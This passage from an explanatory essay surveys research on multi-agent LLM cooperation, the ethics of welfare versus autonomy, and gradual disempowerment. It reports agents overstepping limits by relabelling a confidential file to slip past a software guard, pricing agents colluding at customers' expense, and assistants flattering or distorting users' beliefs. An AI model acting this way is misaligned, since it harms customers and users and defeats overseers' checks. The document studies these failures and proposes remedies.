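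Agents also did better when the researchers added a sentence to their memory inviting them to consider what would happen if everyone did the same. The resource lasted four months longer on average. However, the sentence also stated the largest amount that everyone could safely take, so some of the improvement may have come from that number rather than the moral reasoning.

These models are long out of date, but newer ones have failed in similar ways. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had four copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3 each manage a household, with all four households sharing an energy reserve for 24 rounds. The agents could not communicate, and each was told to keep its own household supplied. All three models preserved the reserve when it could refill as fast as the households needed energy. When the households'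 needs exceeded the maximum refill rate by 20 percent, the agents nearly emptied the reserve in 29 of 30 runs. The households then had to rely on backup power from the grid, and at least 93 percent of that backup use came in the second half of the runs.

The researchers also calculated what two kinds of ideal decision-maker would do. A planner serving all four households would have preserved the reserve by cutting some of their use. Four purely selfish households would also have preserved it if they gave enough weight to the future, so selfishness alone doesn't explain the failure. The agents behaved most like selfish households that discount each later round by 8 to 10 percent. They may have been shortsighted, or they may not have understood how the reserve refills, and the experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

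Longer reasoning reduced Gemini's average shortfall from 46 to 10 percent of the level at which the reserve refills fastest, but it made no significant difference for the other two models. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that reasoning models cooperated less than other models in games about contributing to a common fund. Some capable models also withhold help they could give at no loss to themselves. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), OpenAI's o3 used terms such as "leverage" and "bargaining position" 373 times, although its environment had no market.

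Willis and colleagues studied much larger groups. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies with either a selfish or a collective attitude, then turn them into code. Simulating groups of up to 256 agents therefore took little computation. In one test, 512 simulated users each chose a model and an attitude, and tended to copy users whose agents had earned more. The table shows total welfare after 2,000 rounds of copying, on a scale from 0 percent (the worst possible) to 100 percent (the best).

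| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Contributing to a common fund | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster, which takes half the group | 57% | 23% |
| Harvesting a shared resource | 91% | 15% |

In the first game, each player keeps one unit or contributes it, and the game doubles all contributions and shares them equally among the players. Everyone ends up with 2 units if all contribute and 1 if nobody does, so the price of anarchy is 2 for a group of any size. But a contributor gets back 0.5 units for each unit given in a group of four, and only 0.03 in a group of 64. A small group is also more likely to consist entirely of cooperators by chance, and other users then copy the successful group's behavior.

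In the large groups, only 9 to 19 percent of users still chose a collective attitude at the end. Willis and colleagues present this as a risk, not a forecast. Their users could see one another's earnings and had no brand loyalty or switching costs, and their agents were anonymous and could not communicate with each other.

### When agents try to help the group

Telling every agent to maximise the group's total welfare can make matters worse. In *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, Abdullah X (2026) tested four agents that shared 100 units of computing capacity under nearly the same rules as the example above. Each agent saw what all four tasks needed and made one request, and the system scaled the requests down only if they totalled more than 100. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Mistral Small 4, GPT-4.1 Mini and DeepSeek V3.2.

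When GPT-4.1 Mini agents were told to serve their own principals, they asked for what they needed, and average efficiency was 0.997. When they were told to maximise total welfare, average efficiency fell to 0.825. Some agents reasoned that they should request enough for the wider group's needs, but each agent's allocation went only to its own task. When several agents exaggerated their needs out of goodwill, they distorted the division just as greedy agents would have. The result comes from one model in 24 one-round scenarios, and Abdullah X noticed it only after the planned analysis, so it still needs a dedicated test.

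*The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli, 2026) describes a simulation that produced a different kind of misguided help. Five small models lost energy whenever they generated text, and larger models lost more for the same amount of text. Agents earned energy by answering exam questions, and an agent that ran out shut down until another agent donated some. The researchers ran the 30-round simulation five times with the goal of maximising the agent's own energy and five times with the goal of maximising the group's total.

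With the selfish goal, nobody donated. The three smallest models, each with about four billion parameters, stayed active throughout and earned 1.13 to 1.42 units for every unit they spent. The two larger models lasted only 14.0 and 5.2 rounds on average. With the shared goal, those averages rose to 19.2 and 10.4 rounds, mainly because the smaller models kept reviving the larger ones. One small model spent 29 percent of its turns donating and ran out of energy in two of the five runs. No model earned as much as it spent under the shared goal. The average total of active rounds across all five models barely rose, from 109 to 112 out of a possible 150.

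The donations were generous but didn't serve the agents' assigned goal. The larger models earned back only 0.36 to 0.45 units of energy for each unit they used, so reviving them usually lowered the group's total energy. The same donations would have made more sense if the goal had been to keep every agent running. Discussion helped both selfish and cooperative agents coordinate. Agents chose the same job about 21 times per run when they could not talk. When they could, selfish agents did so 13 times and cooperative agents 9 times. But discussion also used energy, and agents that could not talk used less and stayed active longer on average. For example, the two larger models with the selfish goal lasted 27.2 and 15.6 rounds without discussion, compared with 14.0 and 5.2 with it.

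Agents' general values also affect collective outcomes. In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) placed 25 GPT-4o agents in a simulated community with three factories. Each agent needed about one unit of resources a day, and the factories could initially produce at most 25 in total. Agents could share information, give gifts or attack one another. The researchers used prompts to strengthen or remove each of psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values.

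Removing benevolence or security made the population collapse quickly, while emphasising power kept it low. The researchers estimated that a community without any added values could lose about 19 members from its stable size before it declined irreversibly, compared with about five for a community with benevolence removed. Survival dropped sharply once about a quarter of the agents lacked benevolence.

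Some results were counterintuitive. Removing tradition made communities sturdier, although emphasising it coincided with more cooperation. Emphasising benevolence coincided with more flattery, and removing the desire for power made communities more fragile. Zhang and colleagues describe the setting as a stress test in which agents need one another to survive, so benevolence may matter less where resources are plentiful. They also used GPT-5 to label the agents' behaviour, and it may share some of the agents' biases.

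### Prices, caps, reputation and shared rewards

In the example with 100 units, the simplest remedy is to charge for each unit. A needed unit is worth 1 and a spare one 0.2, so if every unit costs 0.5, an agent will buy exactly what its principal needs. This works without information about anyone's needs. But a rich principal may pay more for a spare unit than a poor one can pay for a unit she urgently needs. Harm to bystanders, such as a stranger's wasted evening, is also hard to price, and charging the agent doesn't compensate the stranger unless someone passes the money on.

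A cap is easier to run, but it can't adjust to changing needs. A cap of 25 units gives too little to an agent that needs 40, while a cap of 40 still lets an agent that needs 10 request four times as much. Agents may also treat a cap as a target. Abdullah X limited requests to 30 units and compared agents that could see this limit with agents that could not. Among agents that needed less than 30, seeing the limit raised the number of requests for exactly 30 from 0 to 7 out of 256 when the agents served their own principals, and from 2 to 16 out of 256 when they served the group. A short instruction to request only what the task needed brought both numbers back to 0. The next table compares several rules for the GPT-4.1 Mini agents that were trying to maximise total welfare.

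| Rule | Average efficiency |
|---|---|
| No cap | 0.825 |
| Visible cap | 0.903 |
| Visible cap and an instruction to ask only for what is needed | 0.930 |
| Hidden cap | 0.958 |
| Higher prices when demand is high | 0.968 |

Telling the agents to look after their own tasks, without any cap, gave 0.997, which was better than any of these rules. This worked because these agents didn't exaggerate, but an agent that could use spare units might.

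Rules also need enforcement that agents can't get around. In another experiment by Abdullah X, an agent had a confidential file that needed approval before it could be sent to an outside organisation. With no rule in place, agents sent the file without approval in 12 percent of 384 runs. Detailed written instructions reduced violations to zero. A software guard that checked the file's current label let violations through in 5.7 percent of runs, because some agents relabelled the file first. A guard that checked the original permission blocked every violation. Agents attempted one in 51 runs, and in 44 of those they then finished the job in a permitted way.

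The political scientist Elinor Ostrom documented how human communities have long managed pastures and fisheries by monitoring use, setting quotas and punishing repeat offenders more severely. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends looking to these methods for AI agents, and warns that agents that respect a shared resource will lose out to agents that don't. Such rules need someone with authority over every agent that uses the resource, which a company has over its own agents but nobody has over all the agents on the internet.

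Reputation can work without a central authority if agents recognise one another, expect to meet again and use their memory of past encounters well. Longer memories don't always help. In one set of tests in *The Memory Curse* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 99 percent of rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, the standard two-player social dilemma, when it had access to one past round, but in 25 percent when it had access to 80. Llama 3.3 cooperated in every round in both cases. Bad reputations may also attach to the wrong party, since people can replace an agent or give it a new account.

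The last remedy is to give each agent a share of the others' rewards, as a caring coefficient does. In the game with the common fund, contributing costs a player 1 − 2/*n* and brings the other *n* − 1 players 2/*n* each. If an agent gives everyone else's reward a weight of *w*, it contributes when

$$w > \frac{n-2}{2(n-1)}.$$

The threshold is one third in a group of four and just under one half in a group of 64, so moderate concern for others is enough even in a large group. But a principal whose agent contributes earns less than one whose agent doesn't, so principals may not choose agents that contribute unless others do too. The agents must also understand what helps the group, which GPT-4.1 Mini and the donors in the Energy Society did not.

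### Cooperation at customers' expense

Giving competing sellers a shared reward would be a bad idea because they could both gain by raising prices at buyers' expense. If two shops sell the same keyboard for $90 instead of $70, each sale moves an extra $20 from a buyer to a seller, and someone willing to pay only $80 goes without.

Language-model agents can settle on prices above the competitive level without being told to. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 periods, with 21 runs for each of two sets of instructions. The agents were told to maximise long-run profit and could see each other's past prices, but they could not communicate. Under both sets of instructions, prices quickly settled above the competitive level. When the instructions stressed profit and didn't mention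 that undercutting a rival usually increases sales, total profits came close to what a monopoly would earn.

The researchers also tested why this happened by going back to earlier points in the runs and replacing an agent's notes with advice to avoid a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices, so fear of retaliation was at least part of the cause. An August 2026 revision of the paper reports that the main results also hold for GPT-5.2.

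How a firm sets up its pricing agent greatly affects the prices it charges. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied firms with identical products, where the cheaper seller gets every customer. Agents could keep prices high when they set a new price each period after seeing the full history of rivals' prices. They moved towards competitive prices when they saw only summaries of their own profits and updated their pricing plan every 25 periods. A regulator therefore could not predict an agent's behaviour from its instructions alone.

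High prices are harder to sustain with more sellers. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), patient agents raised prices by 22 percent with two sellers, 36 percent with three, 11 percent with four, and 3 percent with five. Pairing language-model agents with an older type of learning algorithm also prevented stable coordination. But firms don't choose their software to protect customers, and Bichler and colleagues found that mixtures of different language-model agents could keep prices above cost. Tuning agents' instructions for profit may make the problem worse, since *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) found that it made collusion more stable.

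*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) argues that high prices don't prove collusion, because collusion depends on how each agent would respond if another cut its price. To test for it, researchers have to make one agent cut its price and see whether the others punish it. The distinction between colluding and just failing to compete matters in court, where competition law mainly targets agreements between people, but it matters less to customers, who pay the same high price in both cases.

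Agents can more easily work together to preserve a lake when they meet repeatedly, see what the others did and expect retaliation if they stop cooperating. The same conditions can also help them overcharge customers. A test of how well agents cooperate would therefore rate a successful cartel highly, unless it also measured what happened to the people outside it.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe a similar problem on the scale of a whole society. They argue that humanity could lose control of its future through many small steps, without a sudden takeover by AI, and call this gradual disempowerment. The economy, culture and the state have so far depended on human work and thought, which gives ordinary people some influence over them. For example, a government that relies on taxes from wages has a reason to keep workers healthy and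 educated. As AI replaces people in these roles, that influence weakens.

Each step toward handing decisions to AI can be sensible for whoever takes it. A company that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that slows automation may fall behind its rivals. The effects can also spread, because economic power shapes culture and politics, which in turn shape the economy. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that humans' loss of influence could become effectively irreversible and amount to an existential catastrophe.

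In a comment on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of its co-authors wrote that even if everyone had a fully aligned AI representative, these agents would not necessarily solve collective action problems in people's favour. For example, if local powers in an arms race each had a highly capable AI diplomat, the diplomats might negotiate an end to it, or they might compete to make threats they can't take back. The co-author is unsure which is more likely, and says it depends on whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone becomes smarter together.

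Critics dispute several steps in this argument. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that handing decisions to AI need not be bad, because people are often selfish and incompetent, and an aligned AI might make better decisions and leave them with more effective control over their situation. It also asks why society couldn't deal with the problems as they appear. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that the mechanisms behind such scenarios depend on uninterrupted progress in AI, which people might disrupt if they resisted as they lost jobs and influence.

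Whether society could respond in time depends on how much power people would still have when the harm became clear. Voters can replace lost wages by taxing AI companies or giving everyone shares in them. But if governments no longer needed people's work or taxes, people would have less leverage to defend these policies. It would therefore be safer to adopt them while people still have that leverage.

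The simulations offer only limited support for the argument. They show that capable agents can miss an outcome that would be better for all of them, but most involve a few agents, simple rules and no government. Real societies have courts, elections and regulators, and have used them to protect fisheries and break up cartels. Kulveit and colleagues worry that these institutions also depend on human participation. A simulation with fixed rules cannot test whether the institutions would keep serving people without it.

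## When protecting welfare and protecting autonomy conflict

An agent that serves everyone may have to choose between giving people what they all prefer and letting each person make their own choices. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, proved that no rule for ranking outcomes can always respect both unanimous preferences and even a minimal sphere of personal choice. One of Sen's examples of a personal choice is whether someone sleeps on their back or their belly, which should be up to them even if most of their neighbours object.

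### Two readers and one book

Sen's proof covers any rule that takes people's preferences and ranks the possible outcomes. The rule has to meet four conditions:

- Universal domain: the rule works whatever people prefer.
- Acyclicity: the ranking never runs in a circle, so some outcome always comes out on top.
- Weak Pareto principle: if everyone prefers one outcome to another, it ranks higher.
- Minimal liberalism: at least two people each have a pair of outcomes whose order they alone decide.

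In Sen's example, two men called Lewd and Prude have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once banned as obscene. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but he would get more enjoyment from making Prude read it. Prude wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |
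| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |

Lewd has the right to decide whether he reads the book, and he wants to, so "Lewd reads it" ranks above "nobody reads it". Prude has the same right and doesn't want to read it, so "nobody reads it" ranks above "Prude reads it". But both men prefer "Prude reads it" to "Lewd reads it", so it ranks higher under the Pareto principle. The ranking is therefore circular, and whichever option an agent picks, another ranks above it.

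The general proof works the same way. If two people decide the same pair of outcomes, the rule fails when they disagree. If their pairs share one outcome, the book example applies. If the pairs don't overlap, suppose Ann decides between *a* and *b*, and Bob between *c* and *d*. Ann ranks the outcomes *d*, *a*, *b*, *c*, and Bob ranks them *b*, *c*, *d*, *a*. Ann's right puts *a* above *b*, and Bob's puts *c* above *d*. Both prefer *b* to *c* and *d* to *a*, so the combined ranking is circular, with *a* above *b*, *b* above *c*, *c* above *d*, and *d* above *a*.

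An agent that adds up people's welfare avoids the circle by always following the unanimous preference. Suppose Lewd values Prude reading the book at 10, reading it himself at 5 and nobody reading it at 0, while Prude values nobody reading it at 10, reading it himself at 6 and Lewd reading it at 0. The totals are 16 if Prude reads it, 10 if nobody does and 5 if Lewd does, so the agent would try to get Prude to read a book he doesn't want to read. If the two men decided for themselves, Lewd would read it. The agent would never pick that outcome, whatever positive caring coefficients it used, because both men would rather Prude read the book than Lewd.

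### Waivers, side constraints and permitted moves

The simplest reply is that the men's preferences cause the conflict. Each cares about what the other reads, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the conditions may become compatible if people's preferences are tolerant instead of "meddlesome". An agent could ignore meddlesome preferences. It would then count only Lewd's wish to read the book and Prude's wish not to, so it would give the book to Lewd. But the agent would have to judge which preferences are meddlesome. A mother who wants her adult son to take his medicine has a preference about what he does with his own body, and few people would ignore her preference for that reason.

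The philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed in 1974 that people give up a right when insisting on it would leave them worse off. If Prude insists on not reading the book, Lewd will read it, which Prude likes even less than reading it himself. Prude therefore waives his right, and "Prude reads it" can be ranked first. Karni calls such rights alienable in *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics*.

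An agent could apply this idea by telling Prude that Lewd will take the book if he doesn't, and asking what he wants to do. But Gibbard's formal rule derives the waiver from Prude's preferences without asking him, so an agent that applied it literally would treat a predicted "yes" as consent. To enforce the deal, the agent would also have to watch both of them to make sure that Prude read the book and Lewd didn't borrow it afterwards. This might intrude on them more than the original problem did.

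Gibbard also showed that broader rights can conflict with each other even without a unanimous preference. Suppose Ann and Bob can each paint their own bedroom door white or blue. Ann wants the doors to match and Bob wants them to differ. Whichever colours an agent picks, either Ann or Bob will want their own door in the other colour, so the agent can't respect both preferences.

Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), took rights out of the ranking of social outcomes. He argued that people's rights fix some features of the world and that society chooses only among the options that remain. An agent built this way would first rule out every plan that takes a personal decision away from someone, then choose the remaining plan that does the most good. Lewd would read the book and Prude would not. The agent would not be entitled to improve on that result, though the two men could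 still make a deal themselves.

An agent that treats rights as side constraints differs from one that tries to minimise violations of rights. A course page from Pomona College explains the difference with a sheriff who could save several innocent lives by killing one innocent person. If rights were goals to maximise, the sheriff should kill that person. Nozick treated rights as side constraints, which rule out the killing whatever it would achieve. Likewise, an agent told to minimise deception might lie to one buyer to stop another agent from lying to three, which a side constraint against lying would forbid.

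Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura (1992) questioned whether Sen had described rights correctly. In their counterexample, retold in Pattanaik and Xu's *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics* (2006), two people each own a white shirt and a blue shirt. The first wants their shirts to match and the second wants them to differ, but neither knows the other's preference. The first most wants to avoid wearing blue while the second wears white, and the second most wants to avoid both wearing blue, so both choose white to rule out their worst outcome. The second would have preferred blue had he known the first would wear white. Under Sen's definition, this result can violate the second person's right to choose his shirt, even though he chose it himself.

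They proposed describing rights as permitted moves in a game. Each person may take certain actions, and others may not interfere in certain ways. If everyone follows these rules, no outcome violates anyone's rights. Ann and Bob can then each paint their own door, even if one of them regrets the result. This suits AI agents because an agent can check whether a move is permitted without knowing anyone's preferences. In the book example, the agent would leave the copy on the shelf and block neither man.

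A list of permitted actions doesn't capture every right. Pattanaik and Xu point out that an employer may fire a worker for many reasons, but not because of her religion. Likewise, an agent that screens tenants could be permitted to reject an applicant but do so for a forbidden reason, which the list wouldn't reveal. The conflict with unanimous preference also remains, since the two readers can make permitted choices that lead to an outcome both dislike.

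Someone must also decide which actions to permit. *On Initial Conferment of Individual Rights* (Suzumura and Yoshihara, 2006) illustrates this with a smoker and a non-smoker in a train compartment. If the smoker may smoke freely, he lights up and the non-smoker leaves. If he needs the other passenger's permission, nobody smokes. The passengers want the same things in both cases, and only the train company's rule differs. Sen made a similar point against his critics: "We must not be too impressed by the 'form' of the 'game forms'." Suzumura and Yoshihara therefore have society choose the rules first, considering how much people value the procedure as well as its results. An equivalent choice for personal agents is whether they may contact strangers until someone objects or only after someone agrees.

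### Satisfied users with less control

Lewd and Prude are invented, but real people also like help that may reduce their control. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) looked for this pattern in about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from December 2025. They used language models to classify each conversation by how much it could distort the user's beliefs, values or actions.

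| What the conversation might do | Severe cases |
|---|---|
| Leave the user with a less accurate view of reality | About 1 in 1,300 |
| Replace the user's own value judgements | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Lead the user to act against their own values | About 1 in 6,000 |

Even the rarest type amounts to about 250 conversations in the sample. Mild cases were much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each type. Many of these users had asked for what they got, such as a verdict on a partner's behaviour or a complete message to send to someone they were dating.

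Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. In some conversations, there were signs that the harm had actually happened. Users who had acted on Claude's advice or adopted its values, and showed signs of regret, rated these conversations lower than average, but users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated theirs favourably.

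The ratings come only from people who chose to give them, and the researchers couldn't see what happened after a conversation ended. Asking for a ready-made message can also be a sensible way to delegate. Still, the results are a reason to be wary of training agents on immediate approval, because people often approve before they know how things will turn out.

HumanAgencyBench, the 2025 test that includes simulated students, measures whether assistants ask clarifying questions, avoid manipulating the user's values, correct misinformation, leave important decisions to the user, encourage learning and maintain social boundaries. Language models simulate the users, and another language model grades the answers. Support for agency was low to moderate overall. Anthropic's models did best across the six areas combined but worst at avoiding value manipulation, so a single score for "agency" can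 hide a serious weakness. Models that were more capable or better at following instructions weren't consistently more supportive.

The benchmark can't show that users would be happier with the highest-scoring assistants. A student in a hurry, for example, may want an answer rather than a lesson. The benchmark's scoring is still based on the assumption that supporting her learning is better, and whether that is right depends on why autonomy matters.

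### Autonomy as a route to welfare

On one view, autonomy matters because people's lives usually go better when they make their own decisions. They know more about their own circumstances than anyone else, they learn by choosing, and they tend to resent interference. The view is strongest as a defence of firm rules. An agent that overrules people whenever it expects to do better will sometimes be confidently wrong, and because thousands of copies share the same model, they will repeat the mistake. A general policy of asking people first could therefore produce more welfare than case-by-case judgement, even if asking looks wasteful in most cases.

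People who hold this view can accept the 2024 definition by Alamdari and colleagues, which protects agency for the sake of welfare. They can also accept a reward that adds other people's expected welfare to the agent's own, if the reward accounts for how much people dislike losing control. They would object to the power objective where pursuing it means giving up large welfare gains to preserve options nobody wants.

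The Anthropic study is only partly a problem for defenders of this view. When users regret a message, their approval was a poor measure of their welfare, and a longer-term measure would do better. Users who remain happy with false beliefs are harder to explain. If welfare is satisfaction, these users are no worse off until the beliefs cause trouble. To say that they are already worse off, defenders need a broader account of welfare that includes being in touch with reality.

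Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, want AI systems to aim at human flourishing, which includes meaning, character and relationships as well as satisfaction. They warn that this aim can turn into paternalism if a system has hidden values and presents its nudges as kindness. Their safeguard is the user's consent. She may authorise an agent to hold her to her long-term goals, but nobody else may set those goals for her.

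Letting an agent enforce a user's earlier decision works well until she changes her mind. Suppose she tells her agent on Monday to block late-night food orders, then tries to place one at midnight on Friday. If the agent refuses, it follows her considered plan but overrules her present choice. If it gives in at once, the plan was useless. A ten-minute delay, agreed in advance, would partly respect both decisions, but her consent on Monday doesn't settle how long the delay should be.

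### Autonomy as part of a good life

Someone may instead value autonomy for its own sake. Suppose an agent could choose a person's job, friends and hobbies better than she could, and she would be content with every choice. Many people would still think she had lost something, because her life would no longer be her own work. This view explains why Matt Robb could object even to a visit that went smoothly. It also explains what is wrong with a happy user's false beliefs, since she is basing her decisions on a mistaken picture of her situation.

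Heitzig and Potham note that philosophers have defended a duty to empower others on several grounds, including duty and virtue as well as consequences. Their power objective seems a natural fit for protecting autonomy, but it measures only what a person could achieve, not whether her goals are her own. If an agent persuaded five friends to like pizza, each would have as many restaurants to choose from as before, so neither maximum empowerment nor individual power would fall, even if the agent had used flattery and selective facts. An objective that protected autonomy in this sense would need a separate limit on how an agent influences what people want.

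If autonomy is one good among several, an agent must weigh it against the others. Asking the user about every purchase protects her control but takes time she would rather spend on something she cares about. She can also use her autonomy to delegate. An agent that kept returning decisions she had deliberately handed over would fail to respect that choice, so asking her more questions doesn't always give her more autonomy.

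### Claims that nobody may trade away

When a person says the decision about her front door is hers, she usually means both that her control is valuable and that she has a claim others may not set aside just because they would gain more than she would lose. The best-known principle of this kind is John Stuart Mill's harm principle, from *On Liberty* (1859), which permits the use of force against a competent adult only to prevent harm to other people. Others may argue or plead with her for her own good, but they may not force her.

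Mill's example of an unsafe bridge gives agents a useful rule. If a man is about to step onto a bridge that is certain to collapse, and there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, the bystander should warn him and let him decide. An agent following this rule could stop a payment to a fraudulent account if its user plainly didn't know about the fraud. It could warn her about a risky investment but couldn't secretly cancel the order.

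The principle doesn't make every loss a wrong. Mill held that someone who loses a competition has no claim against the winner unless the winner used force or fraud, so an agent may bargain hard over a keyboard. He defended the principle by its long-run benefits, so his reasons are close to the first view. Nozick and others instead treat rights as basic. Both approaches could give an agent the same rule, but someone who follows Mill has a reason to revise it if it makes people's lives worse.

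Pattanaik and Xu use the philosopher Joel Feinberg's distinction between negative rights, which forbid others to do something, and positive rights, which oblige others to act. A stranger has a negative right not to be deceived by an agent, but usually has no positive right to its help. This limit keeps the demands on agents manageable. Pattanaik and Xu also distinguish rights from freedom, observing that warlords may be free to kill without having a right to do so.

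The natural formal objective is a limit for each person instead of a term in a sum. An agent would choose the policy that does best for its principal, subject to

$$\Pr{}_{\pi}(\text{the agent violates } i\text{'s claim}) \le \epsilon \quad\text{for every person } i.$$

A caring coefficient doesn't provide this protection, because a large enough gain elsewhere can always outweigh a finite coefficient. A limit on people's combined power doesn't provide it either, because it doesn't protect any particular person.

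The limit ε is hard to choose. If it is zero, a delivery robot can never leave the depot, because every trip carries some risk of injuring someone. If it is one in 1,000 for each encounter, an agent that deals with 10,000 people a day may violate the claims of about ten of them. Any workable limit therefore brings back some weighing of risks against benefits. Claims can also conflict. *The Construction of Rights* (2003) gives the example of one person's free speech and another's privacy, and argues that such conflicts don't show that the rights are unreal. An agent would still need to know which claim should take priority.

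### Options at someone else's discretion

An agent can respect every claim people have and still leave them dependent on its goodwill. Pettit (2006) contrasts freedom as non-interference with freedom as non-domination, an idea from the Roman republican tradition. Republican thinkers often illustrate the difference with a slave whose kind master never interferes with him. On this view the slave isn't free, because he can do as he likes only for as long as the master allows it.

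Empowerment scores miss this because they measure what happens when a person acts, given how the agent actually behaves. For example, the housemate with four possible breakfasts might live with a robot that can lock the food cupboard. The last column of the table shows how much empowerment she would keep if the robot used all its power against her.

| Arrangement | Empowerment in bits | Worst case in bits |
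|---|---|---|
| The cupboard has no lock | 2 | 2 |
| The robot could lock it but never does | 2 | 0 |
| The robot locks it one morning in a hundred, at random | 1.98 | 0 |
| The robot can lock it only with her consent | 2 | 2 |

The usual score is the same for a cupboard without a lock and one that the robot could lock but leaves open. Heitzig and Potham's measure has the same limitation, because their axioms make a person's capability depend on the probabilities of events under the agent's own policy. They could reply that an agent that reliably protects people's power doesn't threaten them. But its owner might change its instructions, or an update might change its behaviour, and the housemate would have no say in either.

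The worst case is too strict to be an objective on its own. Any strong flatmate could stand in front of the cupboard, so everyone who lives with others would score zero. A better measure would count only power that the affected person can't control and the agent doesn't have to answer for. The housemate could then accept a lock that operates under rules she helped to make and can challenge. This gives republicans a reason to care about shutdown controls and complaints procedures even when an agent has done nothing wrong.

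Christian List's *The impossibility of a Paretian republican* (2004) shows that non-domination is formally very similar to Sen's minimal liberalism and conflicts with unanimous preference in a similar way. List also argues that republicans can't easily avoid this conflict by assuming that people have tolerant preferences. If the housemate in the kitchen is safe only because the robot's owner happens not to be meddlesome, she still depends on the owner's goodwill.

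### Reasons that each person could accept

On the remaining view, an agent should be able to justify its actions to each person they affect. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued that an act is wrong if every principle that would allow it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. Each person's objection counts separately, so many people's trivial complaints can't outweigh one person's serious complaint.

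Scanlon's example is a worker trapped in a television station, where fallen equipment is giving him painful shocks. Freeing him would interrupt a World Cup match for millions of viewers. If the interruption would mean a loss of 0.01 for each of a million viewers, and staying trapped would mean a loss of 1,000 for the worker, the viewers' total loss would be 10,000, so an agent that minimises the sum of losses would leave him there. On Scanlon's view, no viewer's objection is nearly as strong as the worker's, so the station should interrupt the broadcast.

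Gabriel and Keeling (2025) argue in *A Matter of Principle?* that following a user's intentions, or being helpful, honest and harmless, is an incomplete target for AI that nobody has properly justified to everyone affected. Because people in a plural society disagree about what is valuable, Gabriel and Keeling would align AI systems with principles that come out of a fair process. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reach a related conclusion in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They argue that preferences don't capture everything people value, and that adding preferences up doesn't settle how to treat people who disagree. They propose that an AI system should follow standards that suit its social role, such as that of an assistant, and that the relevant stakeholders have agreed on.

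One simple way to put such a view into a formula is to choose the principle *p* whose strongest individual objection is weakest:

$$\min_{p}\;\max_{i}\; c_i(p),$$

where $c_i(p)$ is the strength of person *i*'s objection. Suppose one principle lets a seller's agent confirm that he is at home without checking. A buyer who wastes a trip has an objection of 20. A principle that requires the agent to check costs the seller a short delay, an objection of 1, so the agent should check. Hard bargaining comes out differently. If it moves $10 from the buyer to the seller, a ban would move the same $10 back, so neither has the stronger objection. The buyer may also want an agent to bargain for him next time.

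This resembles maximin, but it compares what people stand to lose under each principle instead of how well off they are overall. People can also object on grounds other than welfare. Robb could reject a principle that lets agents invite strangers to people's homes unasked, just because it gives him no say. People who hold this view would therefore reject any objective based only on welfare, and any sum that lets many small gains outweigh one person's serious loss.

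Comparing objections one person at a time makes it hard to explain why numbers seem to matter. If an agent can save either one person or five from the same injury, all six have equally strong objections to being left out, yet most people would save the five. An agent also needs to know whether to weigh the objections people have before or after they learn who is harmed, and contractualists disagree about this. Suppose an agent saves each of a million users an hour a year but will seriously injure one of them. Each user might accept the tiny risk in advance, but afterwards the injured user has a much stronger objection than anyone who would have lost an hour.

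Reaching agreement also takes time, and an agent can't consult everyone it affects before sending each message. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Resource-Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* that agents approximate the agreements people would reach, using shortcuts that give up some accuracy to save effort. An agent might follow an existing rule in familiar cases and, in unusual ones, work out what the parties would accept if they bargained. It could spend more effort when the stakes are higher.

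This makes the approach practical, but the agent is still only predicting what people would agree to. An agent that read Robb's "always allow" setting could easily have concluded that he would accept a pickup at his home. He would not have, and the agent could have messaged him to ask. The buyer was harder to consult about the rules, but the agent didn't need his views on agency or welfare to know that he would object to waiting outside for someone who wasn't there.
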